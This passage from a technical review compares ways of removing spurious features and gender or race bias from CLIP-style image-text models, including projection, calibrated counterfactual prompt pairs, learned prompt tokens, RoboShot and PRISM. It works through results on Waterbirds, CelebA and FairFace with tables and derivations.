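| Source | Encoder | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 39.6 → 48.1 | unclear |
| Chuang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 45.3 → 61.4 | 72.8 → 71.1 |
| Molahasani and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 38.3 → 62.0 | 75.8 → 70.3 |
| Molahasani and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 36.4 → 69.5 | 72.8 → 82.6 |

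With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where the baselines are nearly equal, the gain is 24 points in one paper and 8.5 in the other. The most likely reason is the choice of phrases, since the matrix is the same. However, the *PRISM* paper prints the request to the language model but not the resulting list, so readers cannot tell which phrases made the difference. On CelebA, the phrases that helped ViT-L/14 came with a 5.5-point loss on ResNet-50. Gerych and colleagues also report a gain on CelebA, from 72.8% to 78.9%, but do not say whether the directions in that test came from text or images.

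Results in image search are just as mixed. *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) reports MaxSkew scores on FairFace for plain projection. With ViT-B/32, the gender score improved from 0.206 to 0.146. With ViT-L/14, it worsened from 0.206 to 0.349, which corresponds to one gender's share of the top 1,000 images rising from about 61% to about 71%. The race score worsened slightly with ViT-B/32 (0.743 to 0.755) and improved with ViT-L/14 (0.768 to 0.605).

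### Why a few phrases remove so little

Projection always succeeds when measured using only text, because each projected class prompt has a dot product of exactly zero with every spurious prompt in A, and therefore the same cosine with "land background" as with "water background". Worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 was still only 48.1%, because it depends on how images with different backgrounds differ, and the span of the prompts may cover only part of that difference.

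The shortfall grows quickly as a phrase becomes less accurate. In the three-dimensional example, suppose the phrase's vector has a cosine of 0.7 with the true background direction, and the rest of the vector lies in a fourth dimension that the photograph and the class prompts do not use. Projection then removes 0.7² = 49% of the background's contribution to each score. The photograph scores 0.379 with the waterbird prompt and 0.235 with the landbird prompt, so the classifier still wrongly chooses waterbird. Its answer would change only if the cosine exceeded 0.8.

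Chuang and colleagues suggest that a few prompts may not describe an attribute thoroughly. Their eight phrases for Waterbirds support this. The photographs show oceans, lakes, forests and bamboo forests, but the phrases omit lakes and bamboo and include a mountain and a port.

Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, tested how much the precision of the phrase matters. They projected one vector out of each Waterbirds image embedding, chosen to match the image's background as recorded in the dataset, and then applied the zero-shot classifier.

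| Removed vector | ViT, worst group (%) | ResNet, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 36.1 |
| Text: land or waterbody | 17.5 | 26.6 |
| Text: ocean, lake, forest or bamboo forest | 46.6 | 44.2 |
| Photograph of the exact background | 55.5 | 75.2 |

Removing the embeddings of the broad phrases made results worse, even though the correct phrase was always chosen. Removing those of the specific phrases helped, but removing the embedding of the actual background helped much more, especially with the ResNet. Every row used the same projection method, so the differences come from the vectors removed.

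Dai and Joshi's explanation is that text embeddings encode context that the text does not mention. They found that the prompt "a photo of a camel" was markedly similar to photographs of deserts without camels, and that prompts for landscapes were similar to photographs of the animals that usually live there. If the embedding of "a photo of a waterbody" partly encodes ducks in the same way, projecting it out removes some of the evidence for waterbirds. The effect varies, however, and the prompt for a dog was about as similar to photographs of forests as to photographs of deserts.

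The CelebA result is harder to attribute to poor description, because Chuang and colleagues consider gender relatively easy to put into words. The untreated classifier's gap is much smaller on CelebA, so there was less to gain. Their six gender prompts also share content unrelated to gender, such as "photo" and "celebrity", and projection removes that too.

A control in Dai and Joshi's CelebA experiment suggests how much such shared content can matter. They trained a linear probe for blond hair on the ViT's image embeddings, then projected a text embedding out of each image embedding. Removing the prompt for the person's own gender raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 68.3%. Removing either the prompt for the opposite gender or a meaningless string of letters and digits raised it to 61.7%, about two-thirds of that gain. Text embeddings share a large component, so removing almost any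 of them probably shifts the probe's scores by a similar amount for every image, much as moving the threshold between "blond" and "not blond" would. An improvement after projection is therefore weak evidence that the phrase captured the feature, unless removing a meaningless phrase produces a clearly smaller improvement.

Chuang and colleagues' remedy is their calibration step, which raises the ResNet-50 result on Waterbirds from 48.1% to 74.0%.

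## Counterfactual prompt pairs and learned prompt tokens

A counterfactual prompt pair consists of two prompts that differ only in the spurious feature, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". A matrix that removed gender perfectly would map both embeddings to the same vector. Chuang and colleagues therefore calibrate P₀, the projection matrix built from the spurious prompts, so that each pair's embeddings nearly coincide.

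### The calibration loss

Suppose there are n pairs, and let dₖ be the difference between the two prompt embeddings in pair k. The calibrated matrix is the P that minimises

$$\|P - P_0\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\|P d_k\|^2$$

The first term adds up the squared differences between the entries of P and P₀, so it keeps P close to the original projection. The second is the average squared distance between the members of a pair after P has acted on them, and λ sets its weight. Setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives

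$$(P - P_0) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\,P\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k d_k^{\top} = 0$$

Collecting the terms that contain P and multiplying by an inverse gives the solution:

$$P^{*} = P_0\left(I + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k d_k^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

The inverse always exists, because the sum adds only non-negative amounts to the identity matrix. Computing P* takes one matrix inversion and no training.

Suppose there is a single pair, its members lie 0.5 apart, and λ is 1,000. The matrix in brackets multiplies a vector's component along their difference by 1 + 1,000 × 0.5² = 251, so its inverse shrinks that component to 1/251 of its size. The inverse leaves everything perpendicular to the difference unchanged. P₀ then acts on the result.

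Calibration therefore shrinks the component along a pair's difference, whereas projection removes it completely. For a pair 0.5 apart, calibration leaves only 1/251 of that component, so the methods barely differ. For a pair only 0.02 apart, it divides the component by 1.4, which leaves 71% in place.

Dividing by the number of pairs has a similar effect on content that appears in only one pair. In a related experiment by Chuang and colleagues, with 80 pairs of job prompts and λ = 500, the average distance between the male and female versions fell from 0.56 to 0.14. If all 80 differences had been the same vector, the distance would have fallen below 0.01. Much of each difference must therefore be specific to the job.

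The formula also implies that calibration has no effect when the pair differences lie in the span of the spurious prompts. Calibration then shrinks only components that P₀ already removes, so P* equals P₀. If the text encoder were exactly additive, "a male celebrity with blond hair" minus "a female celebrity with blond hair" would equal "a male celebrity" minus "a female celebrity", which is in the span of the CelebA spurious prompts. Any gain from calibration on CelebA must therefore come from the text encoder's departures from additivity.

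P* is generally not a projection, since applying it twice shrinks the differences further. Applying P* to the images as well as the prompts would change the scores, but doing the same with P₀ would not. Chuang and colleagues apply P* only to the text.

### Equal similarity to both members

The same solution follows from a requirement on a single prompt. A prompt that mentions a doctor but no gender should be equally similar to the male and female versions. Starting from the encoder's embedding z₀, Chuang and colleagues look for the vector z that minimises

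$$\|z - z_0\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(d_k^{\top}z)^2$$

The product dₖᵀz is the difference between z's dot products with the two members of pair k. Multiplying z₀ by the inverse matrix from the calibration formula gives the minimiser, and applying P₀ to the minimiser gives P*z₀. In the one-pair example, if the original embedding's dot products with the two members differ by 0.1, the new embedding's differ by 0.1/251, or about 0.0004.

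Bolukbasi and colleagues used a similar step for word vectors, but they moved the gendered words until every neutral word was equally far from both words in a pair. Moving the neutral prompt suits a classifier better, because the classifier's weights come from that prompt. Both versions equalise similarity only between texts, so a prompt that is equally similar to two gendered sentences can still be more similar to photographs of men than of women.

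### Results in classification and retrieval

The table shows Chuang and colleagues' results for the untreated classifier and for the calibrated projection with λ = 1,000.

| Dataset | Encoder | Worst group (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 39.6 → 74.0 | 77.3 → 78.7 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 45.3 → 68.8 | 84.4 → 84.5 |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 75.9 → 82.2 | 82.3 → 84.4 |
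| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 72.8 → 76.1 | 87.6 → 86.2 |

Worst-group accuracy rises in all four cases, and average accuracy falls only in the last. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, compared with projection by P₀ alone, calibration raises worst-group accuracy by 26 points but lowers average accuracy by 5 points from 83.6%.

The value of λ matters little within the range tested, as the formula predicts for large differences. A pair 0.5 apart already shrinks to 1/51 of that distance at λ = 200. Raising λ from 200 to 1,000 increases worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 from 71.8% to 74.0% on Waterbirds and from 80.7% to 82.2% on CelebA, while average accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 80.8% to 78.7%.

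Chuang and colleagues also tried calibration without P₀, replacing it with the identity matrix. They report that this works well on CelebA, where two pairs are enough to describe the change of gender, but that performance drops on Waterbirds.

The formula also suggests why calibration does so much worse when the pairs lack class names. Pairs such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" differ by a vector that is in or near the span of the spurious prompts, so calibration adds little to projection. If the shortened CelebA pairs were exactly the spurious prompts, their worst-group accuracy of 52.8% would be the result for projection alone, and the suspicious figure of 61.4% would be wrong.

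In image search, the effect varies with the encoder and the attribute. These are the MaxSkew@1000 scores on FairFace before and after calibrated projection, where lower is better:

| Encoder | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 0.206 → 0.102 | 0.743 → 0.638 | 0.797 → 0.641 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.206 → 0.200 | 0.768 → 0.461 | 0.703 → 0.662 |

With ViT-B/32, the change in gender score corresponds to a fall in one gender's share of the top 1,000 images from about 61% to about 55%, but the share barely changes with ViT-L/14. In Dehdashtian and colleagues' test, projection alone raised ViT-L/14's gender score to 0.349, so calibration seems to have reversed that increase without improving on the untreated model.

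### When changing one word changes other content

*Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes counterfactual pairs as very easy to make in text and hard to make in images. Replacing "woman" with "man" in "the woman is shopping" changes only the gender, while changing only the gender of a person in a photograph is a research problem. But CLIP's text encoder learned from captions of real photographs, and photographs that match the two sentences may also differ in clothing, setting or pose, so the sentences' embeddings may differ in more than gender.

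The wording of Chuang and colleagues' prompt pairs for Waterbirds is itself imperfect. Their list for landbirds includes "with land background", "in the forest", "in the water" and "in the ocean", and they pair these phrases with one another. A bird in the ocean is usually swimming, which is real evidence that it is a waterbird. "In the water" and "in the ocean" describe nearly the same kind of background, yet the loss treats any difference between them as unwanted.

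For example, let w and c be perpendicular unit vectors, with w pointing from land to water and c from landbird to waterbird. A clean pair would differ by a multiple of w. If the pair differs by 0.4w + 0.3c instead, calibration almost deletes that mixture, which turns c into about 0.64c − 0.48w. The class direction is now a fifth shorter and leans toward land. P₀ can delete the land component afterwards, but this leaves only 0.64c, a loss of about a third of the evidence about the bird.

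Single words can also be ambiguous. Chuang and colleagues warn that a model may interpret "white" and "black" as the colours of the photograph, although their own race prompts for image generation use both words. Finding a matching pair of words can be difficult too. *GKnow* (2026), which studies gender in language models, compares a model's internal activity on two prompts, so both must have the same number of tokens (the words or word fragments that a model processes as units). If the usual swap changes the length, the test uses a different gendered noun that keeps the lengths equal. Its word lists include "monk" and "nun", but photographs of monks and nuns differ in clothing as well as gender.

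Using many prompt pairs reduces the effect of quirks in any one pair. Molahasani and colleagues have a language model write sets of scene descriptions with interchangeable classes and attributes. More pairs do not help with content that accompanies the attribute every time. Detecting such content requires images that differ only in the attribute. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) describes a way to generate them from 232,000 captions in 7,000 counterfactual sets, using a technique that keeps the rest of the picture fixed within each set. These images could show whether a text direction captures only the attribute, provided the image generator has not added other associations.

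### Learned prompt tokens

A text encoder looks up a vector for each token before processing the sentence. A learned prompt token is an extra vector placed before the text. Its values are learned in training, so it need not correspond to any word. Someone who uses these tokens to remove a bias doesn't have to describe the feature in words, but must specify it another way, usually with labelled images.

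Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, place two learned tokens before queries such as "a photo of a smart person" and leave CLIP's weights unchanged. A second, small network, the adversary, learns to predict a person's gender from their image's similarity scores with a set of these queries. Training adjusts the tokens to make the adversary's predictions as bad as possible. Training requires face photographs with gender labels, which come from FairFace.

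Training against the adversary alone could remove gender information from the scores by removing all information about the image. Berg and colleagues therefore add a contrastive loss on captioned photographs from the Flickr30k dataset. The table shows their results with ViT-B/16. Recall is the percentage of Flickr captions for which the right photograph was among the top five.

| Training of the tokens | Gender MaxSkew@1000 | Recall (%) |
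|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 85.9 |
| Adversary | 0.073 | 64.2 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.247 | 90.6 |
| Both | 0.113 | 88.5 |

Training the tokens with both an adversary and a contrastive loss halves the skew and raises recall. But the tokens were trained on captions from the same collection as the test, and adding the adversary lowers recall by about two points compared with the contrastive loss alone. The tests included adjectives and sentence templates absent from training. A training run took about three hours on one graphics processor.

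On UTKFace, a second set of face photographs, tokens trained on FairFace reduced gender MaxSkew by 37% but worsened another measure of ranking bias by 17%. On FairFace, tokens trained only against gender also reduced MaxSkew for race by 40%. These transfer results appear to come from training with the adversary alone, since the table gives the same 69% reduction for gender. Part of the improvement for race may therefore have come from the scores becoming less informative overall.

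Berg and colleagues' method also leaves the image embeddings unchanged. The adversary receives only the scores for the training queries, so its failure shows only that it could not recover gender from those scores. Gender may still be easy to recover from the embeddings, and scores for other queries may still depend on it.

### Backdoor adjustment and cross-projection

In *CABIN*, Pang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) avoid labelled faces by returning to counterfactual pairs. They use 10 million image-caption pairs from the web to train a small network, the mapper, to turn a text embedding into the embedding of a matching image. They pass the embeddings of "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse" through the mapper, take the difference between the outputs, and project it out of the image embeddings. This addresses the modality gap directly, because the direction lies among image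 embeddings though it came from text.

The method takes its name from backdoor adjustment, a tool of causal inference. If a third factor b, such as gender, influences both the image x and the prediction y, one predicts y separately for each value of b and then averages, weighting each value by its overall frequency:

$$P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) = \sum_b P(y \mid x, b)\,P(b)$$

Here do(x) means setting the image rather than observing it. In Pang and colleagues' version, however, the formula for the separate predictions does not depend on b. All the terms are therefore equal, and since the weights add up to one, averaging them leaves the prediction unchanged. As the method is written, any debiasing comes from the projection alone.

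That projection reduced gender skew fairly well. Pang and colleagues measure skew by comparing a group's share of the confident classifications with its share of the dataset, so their scores can't be compared with MaxSkew@1000. On FACET, a set of photographs of people, the gender score with ViT-B/32 fell from 0.35 to 0.13. On FairFace it fell from 0.40 to 0.25, while DeAR, a method that trains on faces, did slightly better at 0.22. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, barely changed (58.9% to 58.6%).

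Other recent methods use an image's pixels to specify the unwanted feature. *BiPrompt* (Gupta, Das and Sethi, 2026) splits each test image into foreground and background and adjusts the classifier so that its prediction agrees with the foreground and disagrees with the background. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ViT-B/32 from 40.0% to 66.6%. SEraser, an earlier method that learns a prompt for the same purpose, reached 65.3%. In this test, both methods used a segmentation model to find the background, which is exactly the spurious feature in Waterbirds.

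*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) moves the learned tokens into the image encoder. One set of tokens produces features for predicting the class, and another produces features for predicting the spurious attribute. Each set of features has its own linear classifier. The method removes the directions used by the spurious classifier from the class features, and vice versa. This is the same operation as P₀, with classifier weights in place of prompts.

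Zhao and colleagues' method does not require anyone to name the spurious attribute. They use a model based on image generation to break each training image into components, then pick the components that most strongly influence the predictions of a classifier trained on the biased data. The selection score cannot distinguish a strong shortcut from a strong class feature, so they assume that spurious features are easier to learn than real ones.

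With class labels for training, the full method reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA while tuning about 0.1% of the encoder's parameters. The ablations suggest that identifying the spurious feature matters at least as much as the projection. Training the two branches without auxiliary labels from another method gave a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 75.3% with random background labels, 83.3% with the method's mined labels, and 90.4% with the true labels. In the same setting, adding cross-projection to the mined labels raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 84.4% to 88.7% but lowered it on Waterbirds from 85.6% to 83.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. Cross-projection helped on both datasets only when the auxiliary labels were used.

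### Naming the background instead of removing it

One can also keep the spurious feature and tell the classifier about it. An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, write a prompt for each combination of class y and context z, such as "a photo of a landbird, on water". They first use CLIP to estimate how probable each context is for the image. They then compute the class probabilities within each context, where all the class prompts mention the same background, and average them:

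$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\,p(z \mid x)$$

For a photograph of a landbird on water, the most important comparison should be between "landbird, on water" and "waterbird, on water". Both prompts mention water, so the background should no longer favour either class.

This too depends on the text encoder not being additive. If it were, adding "on water" to both prompts would leave the difference between their scores unchanged, apart from the effect of rescaling. Conditioning helps if naming the background changes what the class word contributes, for instance if "waterbird" adds less of the water background to the embedding when the prompt also contains "on land".

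The results on Waterbirds are correspondingly erratic. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) for prompts without a background, with "on land" and "on water", and with a longer list of backgrounds that includes places such as forests.

| Encoder | None | Land and water | Longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 35.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.3 | 66.1 | 60.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.8 | 16.1 | 41.1 |
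| ViT-L/14 | 44.6 | 44.9 | 61.1 |

These percentages match the group sizes of the training set, not the test set. For example, 16.1% is 9 of the 56 waterbirds on land. The drop with ViT-B/16 amounts to six birds. A classifier that learns nothing from the training images can fairly be tested on them, but the results are not comparable with most others for Waterbirds. On CelebA, naming the gender raised worst-group accuracy for three encoders and lowered it for ViT-L/14, from 77.4% to 74.3%.

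An and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to wording, and one of their controls suggests that some of the benefit does not come from context. They altered ImageNet pictures in 13 ways, such as turning them upside down, and added a description of the alteration to the prompts. The correct description raised accuracy by 1.16 points on average, while a random string raised it by 0.64 and a wrong description by 0.57.

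### Choosing prompts that separate the classes

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, choose a prompt template for each image without naming or removing the spurious feature. They fill each of 80 standard templates, such as "a photo of a …", with every class name. For each image, they compute the gap between the highest and lowest class scores under each template, and classify the image with the template that gives the largest gap. They argue that a prompt affected by a spurious feature pulls the scores of the right and wrong classes together, so a wide gap indicates that the prompt reflects the class itself.

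The argument holds only if the spurious feature is too weak to decide the outcome. The gap doesn't depend on which class is correct, so a template that gives more weight to water can produce a wide gap in favour of "waterbird" for a photo of a landbird on water. Gupta and colleagues raise a similar objection to test-time prompt tuning because it relies on confident predictions, and a strong background can make a wrong prediction confident.

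On CelebA, templates with wider gaps tended to have better worst-group accuracy for all five models that Ye and colleagues tested. Averaged over those models, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 75.3% with the baseline's template, 74.9% with a randomly chosen one, and 80.6% with the selected one. On Waterbirds, the selected template raised it from 36.7% to 44.9%, but a random template gave 40.1%, so about 40% of the gain came from dropping the baseline's template. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the selected template (41.3%) did worse than both a random one (45.8%) and the average of all 80 (48.4%).

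## Harmful and helpful features listed by a language model

To remove a spurious feature by projection or calibration, a user must first name it. The feature is easy to guess for Waterbirds, but a user with an unfamiliar set of classes may not know what to look for. In RoboShot, Adila and colleagues give a language model only the class names and ask it to list features that could mislead a classifier and features that really distinguish the classes. RoboShot then removes the misleading features from each image embedding and strengthens the useful ones.

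### From questions to vectors

RoboShot sends ChatGPT two short requests, one for "the biased/spurious differences" between the classes and one for "the true visual differences". For waterbirds and landbirds, the spurious differences might be "water background" and "land background", and the true differences might be "short beak" and "long beak".

Each pair of answers s₁ and s₂ gives a difference vector of length 1:

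$$v = \frac{t(s_1) - t(s_2)}{\|t(s_1) - t(s_2)\|}$$

The harmful vectors usually overlap, so RoboShot replaces them with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space. It does the same for the helpful vectors, separately. Each image embedding x then goes through two kinds of step, one for every harmful vector v and one for every helpful vector u:

$$x \leftarrow x - (x\cdot v)\,v \qquad\qquad x \leftarrow x + (x\cdot u)\,u$$

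The removal step is orthogonal projection, followed by rescaling to length 1. The boosting step doubles the component along u and leaves the rest unchanged. As with projection alone, a user could get the same predictions by editing the class prompts instead, boosting first and then removing.

### The landbird over water again

Adila and colleagues apply these steps to their example photograph, whose embedding is 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird. The untreated classifier labels it "waterbird" by a score of 0.10 to −0.10. They assume the language model's answers are imperfect, so the harmful vector is 0.9 water + 0.1 landbird.

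The dot product of the photograph with this vector is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the vector's squared length is 0.82. Subtracting 0.66/0.82 ≈ 0.805 times the vector leaves −0.024 water + 0.220 landbird. The landbird prompt now scores 0.14 and the waterbird prompt −0.14, so the photograph is classified correctly. Boosting with an equally imperfect helpful vector, 0.1 water + 0.9 landbird, then gives −0.001 water + 0.434 landbird and changes the scores to 0.26 and −0.26.

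In this example, removal still gives the right answer when the harmful vector contains some landbird, as long as its landbird component is less than 3/7 of its water component. If the two components are equal, removal leaves 0.2 water − 0.2 landbird. The classifier then wrongly predicts "waterbird", with a score of 0.20 against −0.20 for "landbird", a wider margin than before removal.

### What the two theorems guarantee

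Adila and colleagues also prove how the accuracy of the vectors affects the result. They assume that the embedding space has k perpendicular directions, one for each concept, and that every concept is harmful, helpful or neutral. They further assume that each vector from the language model contains a fixed amount γ of its intended concept and a random amount of every other concept. These amounts are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ².

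One theorem limits how much of a harmful concept remains on average. The limit is proportional to the original amount and to σ²/γ², so it reaches zero when the vectors have no noise. The other theorem states that the average amount of a helpful concept grows at least by the factor

$$1 + \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + (k-1)\sigma^2}$$

Without noise, the amount of the helpful concept doubles. The fraction in this formula is roughly the squared cosine between the vector and its intended concept, and it falls quickly because small errors add up over many concepts. With 101 concepts, γ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the fraction is only 1/2. The limit on the harmful concept then does not guarantee any reduction, although a tighter limit in the appendix shows that only about half of it remains.

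The theorem about helpful concepts also assumes that no image contains a positive amount of a harmful concept, but the photograph with 0.7 water does. This assumption seems to come from a mistake in the proof, which uses the harmful coefficient instead of the helpful one. With the correct coefficient, removal with noisy vectors also takes away a little of the helpful concept, as another theorem in the appendix states, so the true guarantee can be slightly weaker.

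A more serious limitation is that the theorems assume errors are random and average out to zero. If the embedding of every phrase about water is shifted toward ducks, as Dai and Joshi's results suggest it might be, the errors all point in the same direction and the theorems do not apply.

### Results on four image datasets

Adila and colleagues tested RoboShot on CLIP and two other image-text models, ALIGN and AltCLIP. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used PACS and VLCS. PACS has seven classes of object shown in four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches), and each style is a group. VLCS has five classes drawn from four photograph collections, and each collection is a group. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) before and after treatment.

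| Dataset | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | ALIGN | AltCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.9 → 54.4 | 27.3 → 45.2 | 50.3 → 41.0 | 35.8 → 54.8 |
| CelebA | 72.7 → 80.5 | 74.3 → 82.6 | 77.2 → 83.4 | 79.7 → 77.2 |
| PACS | 82.1 → 86.3 | 79.8 → 83.9 | 77.1 → 73.8 | 82.6 → 89.5 |
| VLCS | 20.5 → 33.0 | 4.2 → 12.6 | 33.0 → 39.8 | 24.7 → 25.0 |

Accuracy rose in 13 of the 16 cases. It also rose from 28.9% to 41.6% in a test on chest X-rays with BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images.

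The worst failure is ALIGN on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy fell from 72.0% to 50.9%, which is close to chance for two classes. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy still narrowed from 21.7 to 9.9 points, so the gap alone would wrongly suggest an improvement.

In the appendix, Adila and colleagues plot the embeddings and find that ALIGN's text encoder does not separate the harmful phrases from the helpful ones, so removing the harmful vectors also removes evidence about the bird. Removal generally raises the margin (the score of the correct class minus that of the wrong one) for birds on unusual backgrounds and lowers it for birds on their usual backgrounds, and with ALIGN the loss outweighed the gain.

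### The separate effects of removing and boosting

The next table separates the two steps, again with worst-group accuracy (%). All rows use CLIP ViT-B/32 except the X-rays, which use BiomedCLIP.

| Dataset | Untreated | Removal only | Boosting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.9 | 50.4 | 30.2 | 54.4 |
| CelebA | 72.7 | 81.5 | 71.3 | 80.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 28.9 | 41.8 | 21.8 | 41.6 |
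| PACS | 82.1 | 83.7 | 84.2 | 86.3 |
| VLCS | 20.5 | 22.7 | 29.5 | 33.0 |

Removal accounts for nearly all of the improvement on Waterbirds, CelebA and the X-rays, while boosting contributes more on VLCS and slightly more on PACS. The way the groups are defined may explain this. A list of differences between dogs and horses is unlikely to mention whether the picture is a sketch, so it provides few style features to remove on PACS. Boosting features that describe the object can still help in every style.

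On Waterbirds, ALIGN shows the opposite pattern from CLIP. Boosting alone raised its worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 56.4%, while removal alone lowered it to 41.6%. Users without labelled images cannot tell in advance which step will help their model.

Making the vectors perpendicular matters mainly for boosting. Removing a direction a second time has no effect, but each boost doubles the component along it, so boosting ten near-copies of one vector would multiply that component by about 1,000. When Adila and colleagues used the original overlapping vectors instead, worst-group accuracy with ViT-B/32 fell from 86.3% to 33.0% on PACS and from 33.0% to zero on VLCS, but rose from 54.4% to 62.5% on Waterbirds. They suggest that the vectors were already almost perpendicular in the tasks with two classes, whereas comparing every pair of classes in PACS and VLCS produced many similar vectors.

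A language model can also improve the vector for a feature that the user already knows. In a separate test on Waterbirds, Adila and colleagues removed only "land" and "water". Using the embeddings of these two words raised worst-group accuracy from 29.6% to 31.5%. When they asked a language model for many concepts related to each word and averaged the embeddings, worst-group accuracy rose to 55.1%, although average accuracy fell from 86.6% to 78.8%.

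For users with unlabelled training images and a few labelled ones, Adila and colleagues offer a variant that trains a matrix to lower the images' dot products with the harmful vectors and raise those with the helpful vectors. The training loss has no minimum, because the matrix can keep pushing the harmful dot products further below zero. The result therefore depends on when training stops, and they use labelled validation images to choose that point. With 100 labelled validation images, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.0% to 37.4% on VLCS but fell slightly on Waterbirds, from 54.5% to 53.6%.

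### Dependence on the list

RoboShot's results depend heavily on which language model writes the list. Adila and colleagues repeated the ViT-B/32 tests with three weaker models:

| Language model | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untreated) | 27.9 | 72.7 | 82.1 | 20.5 |
| ChatGPT | 54.4 | 80.5 | 86.3 | 33.0 |
| GPT-2 | 39.9 | 74.1 | 74.0 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA | 36.5 | 82.0 | 71.9 | 18.2 |
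| Flan-T5 | 32.4 | 68.2 | 80.3 | 20.5 |

The RoboShot paper concludes that the method still beats the untreated classifier with weaker language models, but Waterbirds is the only dataset on which all three do. On PACS, all three lower the worst-group accuracy. The prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model. ChatGPT compared the classes directly, whereas GPT-2 and Flan-T5 completed fragments such as "[class] typically" for one class at a time.

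Other teams have had mixed results with RoboShot on Waterbirds. Ye and colleagues tested it as a baseline for their method of choosing prompts. *Target Bias Is All You Need* (Jang, Jung and Wang, 2025) and *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) also tested it as a baseline. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) before and after RoboShot.

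| Source | Encoder | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adila and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 27.9 → 54.4 |
| Ye and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 27.5 → 39.3 |
| Adila and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 27.3 → 45.2 |
| Ye and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 27.6 → 48.1 |
| Jang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 45.5 → 42.2 |
| Mertia and colleagues | ViT-L/14, higher resolution | 39.6 → 41.9 |
| Ye and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 41.0 → 27.6 |
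| Jang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 32.1 → 50.5 |

RoboShot improves ResNet-50's results in one paper and worsens them in another. For ViT-B/32, the papers report almost identical baselines but gains of 26.5 and 11.8 points. The main reason for the difference is probably that ChatGPT can produce a different list of features when asked again, since RoboShot is deterministic once it has the list. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues likewise attribute the method's fragility to the cues that the language model generates.

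The method can also greatly reduce accuracy. When Mertia and colleagues tested it on BAR, a set of photographs of six actions that each usually occur in a typical place, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.7% to zero and average accuracy fell from 96.5% to 24.1%. On BFFHQ, where the task is to classify faces by age without relying on a demographic shortcut, worst-group accuracy fell from 37.6% to 2.8%.

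### PRISM: learning a matrix from scene descriptions

Molahasani and colleagues also begin with the class names, but they use the language model's answers as training data. In their method, PRISM, they first ask the model to list potential biases in using CLIP to distinguish the classes. They then ask it for scene descriptions with marked slots for the class and the attribute, and fill the slots with every combination. This gives descriptions of landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water in otherwise identical scenes.

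PRISM then learns a matrix P from the text embeddings of these descriptions. Let s be the similarity of two descriptions after P has acted on their embeddings. Up to constant factors, the loss is

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{\substack{\text{same class,}\\ \text{different attribute}}}(1 - s)\;+\;\operatorname*{mean}_{\substack{\text{different class,}\\ \text{same attribute}}}\max(0,\; s - m)$$

The left-hand term pulls together landbirds on land and landbirds on water. The right-hand term pushes apart landbirds and waterbirds that share a background until their similarity falls to the margin m. With m = 0.6, a pair with similarity 0.85 adds 0.25 to the right-hand term, and a pair at 0.6 or below adds nothing. Without this limit, training would keep pushing the classes apart even after they were easy to distinguish.

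The calibration loss of Chuang and colleagues only pulls pairs together, whereas PRISM's loss also rises when the classes become too similar, so training favors a matrix that preserves the differences between them. But this protects only class features that appear in the descriptions, and the loss uses no images.

PRISM applies the learned matrix to both images and class prompts. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, average accuracy rose from 89.3% to 93.6% and worst-group accuracy from 36.4% to 84.2%, close to the worst-group accuracy of 86.9% that Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter reached with labelled images. On CelebA, PRISM raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 84.0%. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.3% to 70.2% on Waterbirds and from 75.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. PRISM-mini, which only projects out the listed attributes, scored between 1.4 and 14.7 points lower in these four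 tests.

A margin of 0.6 gave the best worst-group accuracy on both datasets. Too few descriptions gave too little guidance, and too many weakened the distinction between the classes. PRISM needs no images for training, but choosing these settings by worst-group accuracy requires images with group labels.

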